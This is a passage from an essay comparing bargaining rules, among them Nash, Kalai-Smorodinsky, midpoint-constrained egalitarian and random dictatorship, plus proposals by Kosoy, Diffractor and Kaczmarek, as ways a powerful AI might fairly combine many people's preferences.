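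Karos and Rachmilevitch (2025), in *Axiomatic bargaining theory*, derive a rule that gives each party its midpoint plus an equal amount of additional utility. Their five axioms include midpoint domination and superadditivity, which requires that nobody loses when the parties settle two unrelated questions in one bargain instead of two. Superadditivity is attractive for an AI with many questions to settle. However, the result depends on the units in which utility is measured, and De Clippel had already noted that a rule of this kind violates scale invariance. If we measured the square-root party's utility from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, the linear party's share would rise from 61.8 to 66.2 per cent.

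The table compares the rules for a group of two, with one party of each kind, and a group of ten, with five of each.

| Rule | Linear party's share, group of two | Each linear party's share, group of ten | Each square-root party's share, group of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash from zero | 66.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Nash from the random-dictator point | 63.1% | 15.2% | 4.8% |
| Raiffa from zero | 63.0% | 16.3% | 3.7% |
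| Kalai-Smorodinsky from zero | 61.8% | 17.1% | 2.9% |
| Midpoint plus equal gains | 61.8% | 17.1% | 2.9% |

All of these rules meet the minimum guarantee. In the group of two, any rule that gives the linear party between 50 and 75 per cent would also meet it, so the guarantee alone does little to determine which rule to choose.

The order of the rules, ranked by how much they give a cautious party, reverses as the group grows. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives a cautious party the most in the group of two, but ties with the last rule for the least in the group of ten. It gives every party the same fraction of its best outcome, 0.618 in the group of two and 0.171 in the group of ten. A square-root party needs 38 per cent of the resource to reach 0.618 but only 2.9 per cent to reach 0.171. In a group of billions, the linear half would get almost everything. A programmer who rejects the random-dictator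 point because it penalises caution should therefore not switch to Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule because of two-party examples.

The minimum guarantee matters more when it constrains a rule that would otherwise violate it. The egalitarian solution gives everyone the same gain in utility, measured on scales that someone has judged comparable. Suppose that on such scales Ana could gain 100 from having all the land and Ben only 1, and that they can only divide it. Equal gains would leave Ana with about 1 per cent of the land and Ben with about 99 per cent. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2019), in *The midpoint-constrained egalitarian bargaining solution*, propose getting as close to equal gains as possible while giving each of the n parties at least one nth of its ideal payoff. Ana and Ben would then get half the land each. Someone who wants to compare people's utilities but doesn't fully trust the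 comparison could use the guarantee from random dictatorship as insurance.

### Better guarantees than the draw

As a minimum guarantee, random dictatorship also has to be compared with other possible guarantees. In *Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining*, Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin (2021) ask how much a procedure that favours no particular person or option can secure for each person if everyone else is against them.

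With three people and six options, random dictatorship guarantees you at least a one-in-three chance of your favourite. In the worst case, it also gives you a two-in-three chance of your least favourite, because the other two may both choose it. A small change to the procedure reduces this risk. If two people name option A and the third names B, the procedure picks A, B or some other option with equal probability, so the outnumbered person has at most a one-in-three chance of their least favourite. The two who agree are worse off, since the chance of A falls from two thirds to one third.

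Alternatively, each person could veto one option before a lottery decides among the rest. You would then never get your worst option, though the others might veto your two favourites. Neither guarantee is better in every respect. Bogomolnaia and colleagues think that vetoes suit decisions such as appointing someone for life, while random dictatorship suits decisions such as dividing time between activities. Choosing a very powerful AI's values seems much more like appointing someone for life.

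However, giving each person a veto works only when there are more options than people. Otherwise, every option could be somebody's worst, and the vetoes might rule out all of them. The best possible guarantee is then an equal chance of every option, including any that nobody wants.

A powerful AI would have far more options than there are people, so everyone could have some vetoes, but with eight billion people, each could block only about one eight-billionth of the options. Those vetoes would do little to prevent a terrible outcome that appears among the options in countless versions. The protection would also depend on how the options were described. Random dictatorship avoids this problem because it needs only each party's favourite outcome.

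### Three other starting points

If the draw is only a floor, the programmer still needs a point from which to measure gains. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, suggested starting from the death of everyone, assuming that this is what happens if people fail to build an AI that shares their values. Everybody is then sure of an outcome no worse than death. But Nash bargaining from there could treat a notorious person badly if millions of people wanted to see that person suffer, so Kosoy proposed two bargains. In the first, the program evaluates each person's utility as if everyone else were already having the experiences that person wants them to have, so a wish to see others suffer has no influence. The second bargain uses people's real utilities, with the outcome of the first as its disagreement point. If Alice's private paradise contains something Bob can't bear, and his contains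 something she can't bear, they can both give up those features and lose little. The adjustment ignores kindness as well as malice in the first bargain, and people could still create new minds to dominate, which Kosoy concedes can be bad. It also fails against someone who wants to experience another person's suffering from the inside, because that suffering is part of their own experience. Without any adjustment, one person who sincerely preferred extinction to every available future could block all agreement. Kosoy thought that a few people might need a stronger adjustment even so, and it is unclear how to select them without including altruists who worry about suffering.

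Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* starts from a problem with letting each side choose what it will do if talks fail. If you have an option that costs you nothing and that your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, an equal split of the gains gives you $500 for not using it, so you have a reason to invent nasty options. Diffractor's "kinder" fallback is a correlated equilibrium. This is a joint plan, possibly guided by a shared random signal, that nobody would want to depart from if the others kept to it. A threat that you would rather not carry out can't be part of such a plan. Diffractor admits two large gaps in the method. There are usually many such plans with no principled way to choose one, and it is unclear how to extend the method beyond two parties. A commenter also doubted that it removes threats, because in the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards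 each other, a driver may do best by committing to go straight if talks fail. Like random dictatorship, this baseline excludes insincere threats but not those of a fanatic who would enjoy carrying them out. The fanatic's power would be limited to what he could get without a deal, which may be very little for a tiny minority. But everyone else's power would be set the same way, so existing advantages in wealth and force would carry over into the bargain, whereas an equal draw leaves them out.

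Kaczmarek and colleagues give each party a share of the resources equal to its weight, and the disagreement point is what happens if every party spends its share as it likes. This removes the penalty for caution. One linear and one square-root party would start with half the resource each, worth 0.5 and 0.707, and would stay there because neither could gain without the other losing. In a group of any size, each would keep an equal share. Linear parties do as well as in the draw, and cautious ones do better. However, this does not stop hostile parties. If fanatics own 1 per cent of the resources, and a unit used against people does 100 times as much harm as a unit used well does good, everyone else ends up at −0.01, as in the draw. The programmer would have to forbid owners to use their shares against other people, and would then face the same disputes about what counts as harm. Some choices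 also involve nothing that can usefully be divided. At the flooding mine, splitting the bricks between the two shafts would drown every animal, so Kaczmarek and colleagues give the rival theories lottery tickets instead. An AI that had to decide whether anyone may keep animals in cages would also have to return to random dictatorship.
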